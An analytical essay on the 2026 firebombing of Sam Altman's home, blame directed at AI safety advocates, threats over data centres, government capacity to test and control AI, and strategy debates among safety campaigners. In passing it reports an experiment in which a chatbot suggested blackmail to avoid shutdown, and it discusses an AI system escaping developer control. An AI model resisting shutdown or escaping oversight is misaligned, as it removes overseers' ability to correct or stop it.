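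According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama was carrying incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document in three parts. The first part said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. It also mentioned advocating "for others to kill and commit crimes". The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day.

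If he wrote the document, it is strong evidence that a fear of extinction was part of his motive. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and did not want to harm anyone. Both explanations can be true, since a person in a mental health crisis can fixate on a danger that other people discuss calmly. They matter differently in court because attempted murder requires intent to kill.

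State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Ward called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Those charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and the two federal charges carry up to 10 and 20 years (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

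On 8 July the state court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution. Ward said the defence wasn't pursuing diversion for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so the court had not yet decided whether the evidence justified a trial.

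The motive in the second incident is much less clear. San Francisco police investigated a possible shooting near Altman's home on 12 April, seized three guns and arrested two people in their twenties. They booked both for negligent discharge of a firearm, an offence that doesn't require an intention to hurt anyone. Transformer reports that police released both pending investigation and that neither had a known connection to Moreno-Gama. The arrests alone don't show that either person was targeting Altman or cared about AI, though many commentators counted the incident as a second attack on him.

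### The suspect's contact with PauseAI

Moreno-Gama belonged to a public online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the group, attended no events and received no support from it. In a message dated 3 December 2025, he wrote: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" (Fortune (2026)).

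PauseAI has an interest in making the connection look small, but 34 messages in two years is a little over one a month, which isn't much for an online forum. The group banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI's moderators normally do after a ban, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them.

He also seems to have written about extinction on Substack, where an account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. According to NonZero Newsletter, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against what she considers AI alarmism, concluded from some of his forum posts that he had gone through a long radicalisation "shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric".

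She may well be right about where his fears came from, but it is much harder to show that he wouldn't have become violent without them, particularly if he was psychotic. Many people have read the same book and warnings without attacking anyone. Transformer makes a similar point about climate change, where decades of warnings haven't produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some AI warnings say that decisions by a handful of named people will kill everyone within a few years, and that seems more likely to make a frightened person think an attack would help.

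### Who blamed safety advocates

Two days after the firebombing, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that "the doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, said some of the conversation about AI was not responsible and that spreading such ideas had "consequences" (Fortune, 2026). San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric", but in the remarks reported she didn't single out one side.

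Safety organisations had condemned the attack quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "utterly indefensible" the same day. PauseAI accused commentators of using one man's actions to discredit peaceful campaigners. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, which encourages people to work on AI risk, also rejected the blame but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme action. He wants the field to work continuously on preventing radicalisation.

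Krishnan's accusation has two weaknesses. First, AI executives, including Altman, have also said that AI could cause mass destruction, so blaming everyone who talks about catastrophe means blaming the companies too. Gizmodo argued that the executives' warnings were partly a sales tactic. Second, concerns other than extinction also lead people to violence. Days earlier, someone had fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed a data centre, and the note left there was about data centres.

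Sun noticed that most safety experts condemned the attack on Altman, while many people on Instagram seemed pleased by it and some offered to contribute to bail. These comments are poor evidence of public opinion, but they suggest that approval came mostly from people who resent technology billionaires rather than people who study extinction risk.

Officials and writers can also accuse advocates of panic without mentioning violence. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers, and that governments should regulate its uses in each industry instead of AI as a whole. He cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that prosecutors can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products. This is a sensible answer to many harms but a weaker one to catastrophe, since a prosecution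 usually comes after the damage and a company may be using its most dangerous system without releasing it.

### Whether the support is paid for

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has described efforts to communicate AI risk as propaganda funded by "unaccountable dark money". Safety groups do pay for publicity, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the movement describes in some detail:

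- The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects that make videos and other material about AI safety, and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.
- ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million.
- The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they make has to be about AI's effects on society.

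ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, defends this spending as a way to close a "massive awareness gap". The Future of Life Institute points to allies who have no obvious reason to repeat its messaging, including Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. But they endorsed broad aims such as keeping humans in charge, and don't necessarily share the institute's worst fears.

Presenters don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a video sponsored by ControlAI, said he leans towards thinking it is "silly" to believe AI would kill us. That makes it harder to call him a mouthpiece, but it also means a sponsored video isn't reliable evidence of what its presenter believes.

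Some AI safety content deserves criticism. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The detail may have been accurate, but critics can easily cite a title chosen this way as an example of alarmism.

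Sacks's larger claim, that paid campaigning explains why people dislike AI, doesn't fit the polling well. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its concerns about AI. If paid warnings about extinction were driving the hostility, we would expect extinction to rank above jobs and relationships. Local opposition to data centres is mostly about bills, water and noise. AI safety funding has probably helped spread an existing dislike and given some people a new reason for it.

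The industry also pays for influence, and Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million by the time of Transformer's article. Over the past decade, wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, mostly aimed at elite institutions rather than the public. This older spending may have created more distrust than the recent videos. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders find it hard to trust advocates' stated motives when their actions often look the same as deliberate power-seeking.

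### Effects on access and speech

Accusations about funding had reached the courts before the attack. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena to his home, and he accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Answering a subpoena is expensive for a small organisation even if it has nothing to hide, so the subpoenas are a cost to the field. But they came from a company in a private lawsuit, and Krishnan's and Sacks's accusations were public statements, far short of a government investigation of safety groups or their donors.

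The April attack slightly disrupted at least one advocate's efforts to reach lawmakers. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meet members of Congress when it happened. She told Fortune that she began getting questions about the suspect when she landed, and then had to divide her time between those questions and her planned work.

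A bigger fear is that officials will stop listening to safety experts just as they write the rules. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says this has partly happened. She thinks money from both camps has polarised policymakers, so that some embrace AI safety and others, including the Trump administration, push back against it. Congress, though, clearly didn't shut safety out, since members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act and formed a caucus on AI safety in the months after the attack. The summer's accidents probably explain much of that interest, and it might have been greater without the attack.

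The harm from excluding experts depends on what they would have changed. In the worked example, the favourable backlash case lowered R from 0.14 to about 0.128. If blame made a law with that effect ten percentage points less likely to pass, expected R would be only about 0.001 higher. The increase could be far larger if the government ignored experts during an emergency, when one decision about whether to shut a system down might matter more than years of ordinary regulation.

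Fear of blame could also make researchers speak out less. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want AI development shut down. He lost the job but still campaigns on extinction risk from AI. The episode also concerned violent language, which an organisation can reject while continuing to warn about AI.

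A broader rule against alarming language would be much harder to apply. Sun quotes a post under Moreno-Gama's name that accused AI executives of "gambling with your future", and five months later Jacob Coxon used almost the same metaphor when he resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was arguing peacefully about his own profession, and a rule against the metaphor would have excluded his warning, one of the year's most widely read by an insider.

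Coxon's case suggests that the attack didn't stop researchers from speaking, since he published his warning anyway and colleagues supported him openly, but researchers who decided to keep quiet after April would be difficult to count. Hostility from the industry may even help a critic's reputation among voters who distrust it. However, the summer's accidents would also have made people take Coxon more seriously, and nobody has separated the two effects.

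There is less reason to think that companies have begun to dismiss warnings from their own staff because of the attack. OpenAI employs Lehane, who says doomers have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity", but it also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its safety researchers' test results. But failed tests are harder to dismiss than a general fear. An employee who expects trouble from a system that has so far passed its tests can offer only an argument, and a manager who has come to associate such arguments with firebombs may be quicker to reject it.

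## How unrest could weaken a government's ability to manage AI

A government can pass a good AI law and still be unable to use it. If a developer reports that one of its systems has escaped its control, officials have to understand the report, test a copy of the system, keep its weaknesses secret from criminals and decide within hours whether to order a shutdown. If they order one, they have to make the company obey. Any banks or hospitals that use the system also have to believe the official warning.

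All of this takes state capacity, meaning a government's ability to make decisions, staff them with competent people and have them obeyed.

| Capacity | What it is for | How unrest could damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Judging whether a developer's safety claims are true | Threats drive people out |
| Testing | Finding dangerous abilities before release | New staff have to learn the work, and tests stop in the meantime |
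| Secure information | Receiving secrets that attackers could use | Companies stop sharing with an office that leaks or keeps changing hands |
| Fast decisions | Stopping a system within hours | Disorder takes up leaders' attention |
| Enforcement | Making a company comply | Police and lawyers are busy with threats and riots |
| Public compliance | Getting people to follow a warning | People who distrust officials ignore them |

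If a government lost some of this capacity, that could cancel most of the benefit of a safety law. In the favourable backlash case from the worked example, R fell from 0.14 to about 0.128 because the cautious developers became safer. If weak enforcement halved their safety improvement, R would be about 0.139, almost the same as with no backlash.

Many countries are already short of the capacity to manage AI. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing AI and verifying what companies tell them. Testing and verification are the tasks that most need specialists.

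### What the testing bodies have to lose

The main American body for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thinks it needs about $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

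Britain's AI Security Institute says it has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Neither body has the legal power to make a developer hand over a system or to block a release, so both depend on companies' cooperation.

The American centre has already lost a lot of capacity, and there is no sign that protesters contributed. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre also stopped publishing its test results. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the centre had been ordered to stop.

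In October the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre money and influence. It needs more influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as only peripherally involved when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

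In the United States, unrest would add to the damage that ordinary politics has already done to the government's ability to manage AI. Some American expertise is in places that protesters can hardly reach, such as the National Security Agency, whose director received instructions on AI in an executive order of 2 June. Britain has more testing capacity to lose than the United States but much less organised hostility to AI.

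### The Indianapolis shooting and other threats

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired at least 13 shots into the home of Indianapolis councilman Ron Gibson and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Nobody was hurt, but bullets landed steps from the table where Gibson's eight-year-old son plays, according to Wu's *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*.

Gibson had spoken in favour of a $500 million data centre in his district the week before. WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home* makes clear that the Metropolitan Development Commission held the vote on it, although the Miami Herald says Gibson voted for it. Police had arrested nobody by late September, so the note is the main public evidence of a motive. Gibson went to a council meeting that night under extra security.

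Some local officials did not carry on as usual. Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May because of threats about the data centre being built there for Oracle and OpenAI. In August, officials in Emporia, Kansas, moved two meetings online and dropped public comment. Salix, Iowa, a town of 300 people, postponed a vote on a moratorium. The council in Marshall, Michigan, passed a moratorium, and within ten days police warned its members of a credible death threat. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* notes that nobody knows which side the sender was on.

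Some of these threats came from people who had the facts wrong. Leaders of Tyrone Township, Michigan, received messages from across the country saying they should be dismembered, although the township had a moratorium in place and no data centre in development. The threats began after a video showed the leaders refusing to say whether they had signed confidentiality agreements. In Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, the township's supervisor said they could simply have answered no.

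It is hard to say how common such threats are. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found hundreds of posts with threatening language about data centres on X and Reddit between July 2025 and July 2026, with overall discussion surging from April. Most of the directly violent posts were about buildings, and only a small minority threatened council members or planners. According to World Journal, CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports and found dozens of threats, which almost never led to violence but took up hundreds of hours of police time. That would be a lot of time for a small town's police force, but it is a tiny share of police time nationwide.

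Officials were also facing hostility over other issues. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University project that tracks political violence, recorded 550 incidents of threats and harassment against local officials in 2025, over all issues. *Strategies to Protect Local Elected Officials* (Midthun and Spear, 2026) cites the project's finding that such incidents rose 74% between 2022 and 2024. So AI has probably added to an existing problem.

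None of the local officials tests frontier AI, so these cases are limited evidence about catastrophic risk. A town that drops public hearings because of threats governs itself worse, but the country can respond to an escaped AI system just as well as before. There is less evidence of danger to national officials. In June, the authorities disrupted a plot to kill senior officials at a White House event, and data centres' water use was one of many grievances behind it. But in an April note, the Capitol Police identified no threats against Congress motivated by data centres, according to Gadget Review's *Capitol Police Intelligence Unit Tracks AI Data Center Critics*.

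### What happened to public-health officials

The best evidence that hostility can drive out government experts comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone et al., 2022) combined news reports with a national survey of local American health departments, covering March 2020 to January 2021. Departments reported at least 1,499 experiences of harassment, and 57% of responding departments reported at least one. The study also found that 222 public-health officials had left their posts, 36% of them alongside reports of harassment.

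That is about 80 people. If harassment caused all of those departures and none of the others, it raised the total by 56%. An AI testing team of 20 that normally loses two people a year would then lose about three. If the team loses a year's work with each departure, including the time to hire and train a replacement, it would lose roughly 15% of its work instead of 10%. The team could still function unless the people who left were the only ones who knew how to run a particular test.

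The 56% is only a rough guide. Ward and colleagues had no comparison group of officials who weren't harassed, and some of the 80 may have retired or left from exhaustion. News reports will also have missed people who left quietly because of threats. Turnover in public health was high in any case. In *The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees*, Leider, Castrucci and colleagues (2023) found that nearly half of state and local health agency employees in 2017 had left by 2021, and that the departures began before the pandemic.

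Harassment reached junior staff as well as leaders. Bryant-Genevier and colleagues (2021) surveyed 26,174 public-health workers for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in March and April 2021. About 23% said they had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work, and 12% reported receiving job-related threats. The workers chose whether to take part, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

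Government AI testers should face fewer threats than local health officials did. The health officials closed schools and restaurants in their own names, and everyone who disliked the orders knew where to find them. Few people could name anyone who tests AI for the government, and the testers' work doesn't change anybody's daily life. That could change if an agency blocks a popular product or approves one that then causes a disaster.

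But AI specialists can leave government much more easily than a county health officer can. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Jasmine Sun describes many independent writers and policy thinkers leaving for AI companies, partly because they fear that anyone without shares in frontier AI will have no economic power later. Higher pay at AI companies is therefore probably a bigger threat to government staffing than harassment. Harassment could still add to the problem, since a government tester who has just received a death threat may be more willing to accept a company job she had previously turned down.

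Pandemic rules also depended on millions of people wearing masks and staying at home, whereas a safety rule for frontier AI mostly needs a few companies to obey it. Public trust would matter far more after an attack, for example if officials told people to stop using an infected program and half of them suspected a trick. In July 2026, two-thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI effectively, according to a Pew survey cited in L.A. Taco's *SGV Organizers Step Up to Stop Data Centers*.

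### Security powers and critics

Officials who feel threatened may start treating lawful critics as suspects. A police intelligence centre in Philadelphia warned that violent extremists would probably target AI data centres more often. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the centre had only "medium confidence" that data centres in the region would face threats and had no specific information about any plan. The centre's report covered users of a local blog who had talked about burning data centres down, but it also covered people who merely criticised data centres' effect on the environment.

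The Intercept (2026), which obtained the document along with others from similar centres, says there is growing evidence that counterterrorism officials are watching data-centre sceptics in general. It also quotes the defence that the assessments don't treat protected speech as a crime. Writing reports about protesters is far short of using emergency powers against them, and police have good reason to look for whoever shot at Gibson's house.

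If police monitor AI critics, the government could lose information it needs. Regulators rely on outsiders and employees to tell them when a company's safety claims are false. An engineer who sees police keeping files on AI critics may hesitate to call a government hotline. Residents who believe the police are working for the developers are also unlikely to trust the next official warning.

### How alarm can build agencies

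Public alarm can also give a government capacity it would otherwise lack. Congress began regulating car safety nationally in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of selling dangerous cars. The Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970. Those were years of riots in American cities and violent protests over the Vietnam War, so disorder doesn't necessarily stop a government from building competent agencies. However, the rioters weren't angry about car safety, and nobody forced the new inspectors out of their homes.

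For AI, the results so far are mixed. In June, a House committee voted to write the Commerce Department's centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On the right, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) also supported a stronger centre, recommending more money for it and protection from political turnover. Both came before the summer's accidents, so neither was a response to the alarm that followed. By November, after the accidents and the election, the centre's funding was still $10 million and it still had no permanent director.

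New York's new evaluation centre at Binghamton University has funding worth more than five times the federal centre's yearly budget. Whether Congress follows probably depends on whether public alarm leads to more funding before it leads to another fight over who controls the federal centre. An angry public can get an agency created in a few months, but hiring people who can test frontier AI takes longer, and they are unlikely to join if they expect abuse or another change of director.

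### Whether people expect votes to work

The same anger can lead people to pack a council meeting or to shoot through a councilman's door. Which they do depends largely on whether they believe that elections and laws can still change what happens. Heatmap reports that after the Gibson shooting, one popular reply to a post on X said "the only way this ends" was for people to start doing things they couldn't post online, and another called for making officials "scared again". People who think this way believe politics no longer works and see intimidation as a substitute.

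Many opponents of data centres have drawn the opposite conclusion. In California's San Gabriel Valley, several local organisers ran for office in November. One of them, 20-year-old Brandon Macias, ran for a school board even though he said the past year had shaken his faith in government. Elsewhere, voters approved restrictions in almost every place that put them on the ballot, which gave residents good reason to think their votes counted and little reason to threaten local officials.

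This explanation is plausible but still hard to test, because the Soufan data end in July and the police reports that CNN reviewed also predate the election. If it is right, threats should fall in towns where restrictions passed, and fall less in similar towns that never had a vote. Marshall's council received a death threat after giving opponents the moratorium they wanted, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because the threat was anonymous and could have come from either side.

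Local votes may also stop reassuring people if a data centre they rejected is built on federal land nearby. And no town can vote on whether a company trains a dangerous system. Sun told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI industry think the technology's path is fixed and that somebody will build superintelligence regardless. If frightened voters come to believe this too, they will have little reason to wait for the next election.

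## Why safety advocates disagree about encouraging hostility to AI

Safety advocates broadly agree that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how to respond to a public that dislikes AI mostly for other reasons. Some want to direct public hostility at AI companies and stop the most dangerous research. Others want to build a coalition around everyday worries such as jobs and children. A more cautious group would rather persuade officials and run small, single-issue campaigns. Some people think the anger needs to be calmed by sharing out AI's gains.

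### Four strategies and who supports them

PauseAI comes closest to encouraging hostility. Felix De Simone, organising director of its American branch, says a pause is already popular and the group's job is to "channel it into action", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they support its solutions. De Simone thinks advocates shouldn't trust the industry, and he criticises those who see some frontier developers as "good guys" because he believes all the developers are in the same dangerous race.

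The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did much to start the debate about extinction risk, has also begun appealing to the public. Its president, Nate Soares, toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and spoke at the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office. Transformer reports that Soares and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders a month earlier. MIRI is asking people to fear superintelligence, though, not to resent data centres.

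Both groups have reason to doubt that quiet persuasion is enough. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was a success for insiders, but President Trump rescinded it. Geoffrey Miller argues that stigma could deprive AI companies of staff and money, which is another reason to encourage hostility because this effect doesn't depend on government action.

Supporters of a broad coalition think advocates should not start with extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other groups. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people, wants advocates to take "side roads", starting with whatever already worries a family. A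 coalition could also bring in people the field mostly lacks, such as women, who are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to the Seismic Foundation.

Social Change Lab's trial, in which extinction was the weakest of the frames tested, supports this strategy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a comparison from outside the trial. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is a little unfair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, but the petition also stopped the project.

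The Future of Life Institute has tried to build a coalition across party lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, labour unions and a conservative think tank endorsed its declaration of AI priorities, as did Sanders and Steve Bannon. Aims as broad as "Accountability for AI companies" are easy to endorse, and the signatories could still disagree over a specific bill. The range of signatories is still useful. De Simone fears AI will become as partisan as climate change, and one reader of Transformer pointed out that a purely left-wing movement won't persuade a right-wing administration.

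Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, is the best-known defender of expert persuasion and narrow campaigns. He admires Encode, which combines youth advocacy with support for laws against AI-generated child abuse material. He would like similar groups for workers or artists, each speaking for people who really hold its views. A mistake by one of these groups is less likely to discredit every organisation that works on catastrophic risk.

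This strategy can put safety advocates on the opposite side from populists. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. A campaign group led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Foushee, who won narrowly, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

Jasmine Sun argued on jasmi.news for calming the public, saying the conflict can end peacefully only through "some kind of grand bargain", a major policy that addresses people's main fears and redistributes AI's gains. She draws on the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who found that people's attitudes to a new technology depend on how it affects their incomes. Hand-loom weavers resisted the power loom because it replaced them, whereas the telescope threatened hardly anyone's job. Sun admits that she doesn't know what the bargain would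 contain. She also describes a future in which AI is good enough to ruin livelihoods but not to make everyone richer, which would leave little to redistribute.

In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, host Jordan Schneider suggests paying every household near a data centre $20,000 a year for ten years. In a town of 2,000 households, that would come to $400 million, about 4% of the cost of a $10 billion data centre. Leicht, his guest, thinks such payments could buy off most local resistance but not opposition at state or national level, where people object to what data centres represent.

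If sharing the gains worked, it could reduce threats against officials and make them less tempted to pass a badly designed ban. But calmer voters might stop demanding a safety law, so this strategy reduces catastrophic risk mainly if the bargain includes safety rules or officials will pass them without public pressure.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

In September 2025, Leicht gave five reasons why safety advocates shouldn't build a popular movement. He objected to the plan to fund and organise a constituency for AI safety and then point to it when lobbying, not to the public having opinions about AI.

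Leicht's first reason is that the best policy changes faster than a movement can change its demands. It depends on how competitive Chinese models are and whether progress comes from training or from spending more compute on each answer. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united very different people behind one demand, and UKIP, the party most identified with it, then collapsed. Transparency rules are easier to change, but few people will march for them.

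One good reply to Leicht is that voters who distrust an elite can follow a leader from one demand to the next, as they did after that campaign. Nigel Farage, once UKIP's leader, won more than four million votes for Reform UK in 2024 with immigration at the centre of his platform. This is only a partial answer, though, because Farage's new demand appealed to voters, and the next popular demand about AI may not reduce risk.

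Leicht also thinks progress on AI safety is too hard to see. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction, so a movement can't tell whether its last victory achieved anything or agree on what to try next.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons couldn't observe the chance of nuclear war either, so they managed with indirect measures, such as counts of warheads and treaties. An AI movement could count the developers that let auditors test their systems, or serious incidents, which some states now require developers to report. Incident counts would be misleading for a while, because better reporting would make AI look more dangerous, but it seems a competent organisation could handle that.

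Leicht's strongest point is that other causes can take over a movement. He expects organisers to recruit people through fears about jobs, dislike of technology companies and concern for the environment, and he thinks these causes will dominate because they are easier to turn into demands. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, similarly told Transformer that an alliance with anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who badly misunderstand the situation, and he gave data centres' water use as an example.

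McCoy replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it. Extinction already comes last among the public's worries, so a coalition can hardly push it further down. This is a persuasive reason to join in, but it doesn't show that joining in will work. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its members share the goal of limiting warming. Screenwriters, people who live near data centres and people who fear superintelligence have no such shared goal, though she suggests that regular meetings might produce one.

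The events of 2026 mostly support Leicht on this point. The first big federal law after the midterms dealt with electricity bills and faster permits and gave safety advocates nothing. But they hadn't built that movement, so the law is also evidence for McCoy's warning about what happens when they are absent.

Leicht's fourth objection is that organised support looks staged. A senator who hears from 5,000 opponents of AI takes them as a sign that many more people feel the same way, but not if she learns that a safety donor paid to organise them. Leicht thinks the safety movement's opponents could then dismiss genuine public support too. He notes that PauseAI's part in defeating the 2025 ban on state AI laws was tiny compared with that of Bannon's followers, so nobody could use it to discredit the result.

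The best reply is that the backlash arose on its own. Most Americans already opposed local data centres in March 2026, before most of the year's campaign advertising, and fear of extinction was rarely their reason. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president and his wife spent about $390 million between them, mostly to help Republicans, who then lost badly. A politician who has seen those results is unlikely to believe that a few safety donors invented the hostility.

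But this reply also weakens the case for building a movement, since advocates don't need to create anger that already exists. The narrower question is whether they can get angry people to support a safety demand without looking like outsiders exploiting that anger, and paid videos about extinction make that harder.

Leicht's last objection is that extreme or clumsy campaigners will damage the reputation of moderate experts. Most voters know little about AI safety, so a protest may be the first thing they associate with it. He points to how much the fraud by Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, hurt the field, although the press covered that connection far less than it covers a visible protest. Whether extreme campaigners hurt moderates is a question about social movements in general.

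### Leicht's view in 2026

By August 2026 Leicht had changed his view of the politics more than his view of movements. He told ChinaTalk that it wouldn't surprise him if the midterms were fairly quiet on AI, because many politicians were still avoiding the issue. In fact, AI featured heavily in the midterms. He also expected the next Congress to decide that it couldn't face another election without having acted, and the rush of bills since November fits that prediction well.

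He remained sceptical of a broad coalition for a pause, but his reason was more specific than in 2025. He said that if unemployment reached 10%, people would demand a halt to deployment because AI systems would suddenly be everywhere. Such a halt could satisfy workers while leaving companies free to keep developing better models internally.

Leicht was friendlier to a coordinated slowdown that moves some compute from training to serving customers. His main worry was that a pause on frontier AI alone would restrain the United States in one of the few areas where he thinks it has a clear advantage over China, and give China time to improve its chips. He would want Chinese concessions on chipmaking in return, but he thinks these concessions would be extremely hard to verify.

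He also thought good safety policy might not need public pressure. Senior officials had become frightened of AI's hacking abilities, and he thought this could fairly easily lead them to take other catastrophic risks seriously. He gave the interview before the election, and the result may have changed his mind. There was still no binding federal safety law by December, which is some evidence that frightened officials aren't enough, but the new Congress had not yet met.

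### Whether radicals help or hurt moderates

The radical flank effect is the way a movement's extreme wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Extreme tactics may attract attention that benefits everyone in the movement, or make moderates look reasonable by comparison. They may also disgust people so much that they reject the whole cause.

Rogers thinks both can happen and that violence makes the harmful result more likely. Her example of the helpful result is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab concluded from its research that the group had made insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes, according to Transformer. This is suggestive, but it is one case, and British energy bills were rising steeply at the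 time, which would have made insulation more popular even without protests.

Leicht accepts that much research finds that radicals help moderates, but only when the public can clearly tell them apart. He doubts that people could tell them apart in AI safety, where campaigners and policy experts have close personal ties and often share donors. MIRI's president, for example, speaks at street protests and meets senators, so an opponent could easily connect the campaigners to the policy experts.

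How much a radical flank helps probably depends on how well known the issue already is. Suppose 30% of voters are paying attention to AI safety and 60% of those support a moderate group, which gives it 18% of all voters. If a disruptive protest raises attention to 50% but cuts support among those paying attention to 45%, the group's share of all voters rises to 22.5%. But if half of voters were already paying attention and the protest added nobody, the same fall in support would take the group from 30% to 22.5%.

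These numbers are invented, but they suggest that disruption was more useful to AI safety in 2024 than it is now. The summer's accidents and the election brought AI more attention than any protest could. Advocates who still favour disruption would need to show that it draws voters' attention to catastrophic risk in particular, because voters could know a lot about data centres and still hear little about loss of control.

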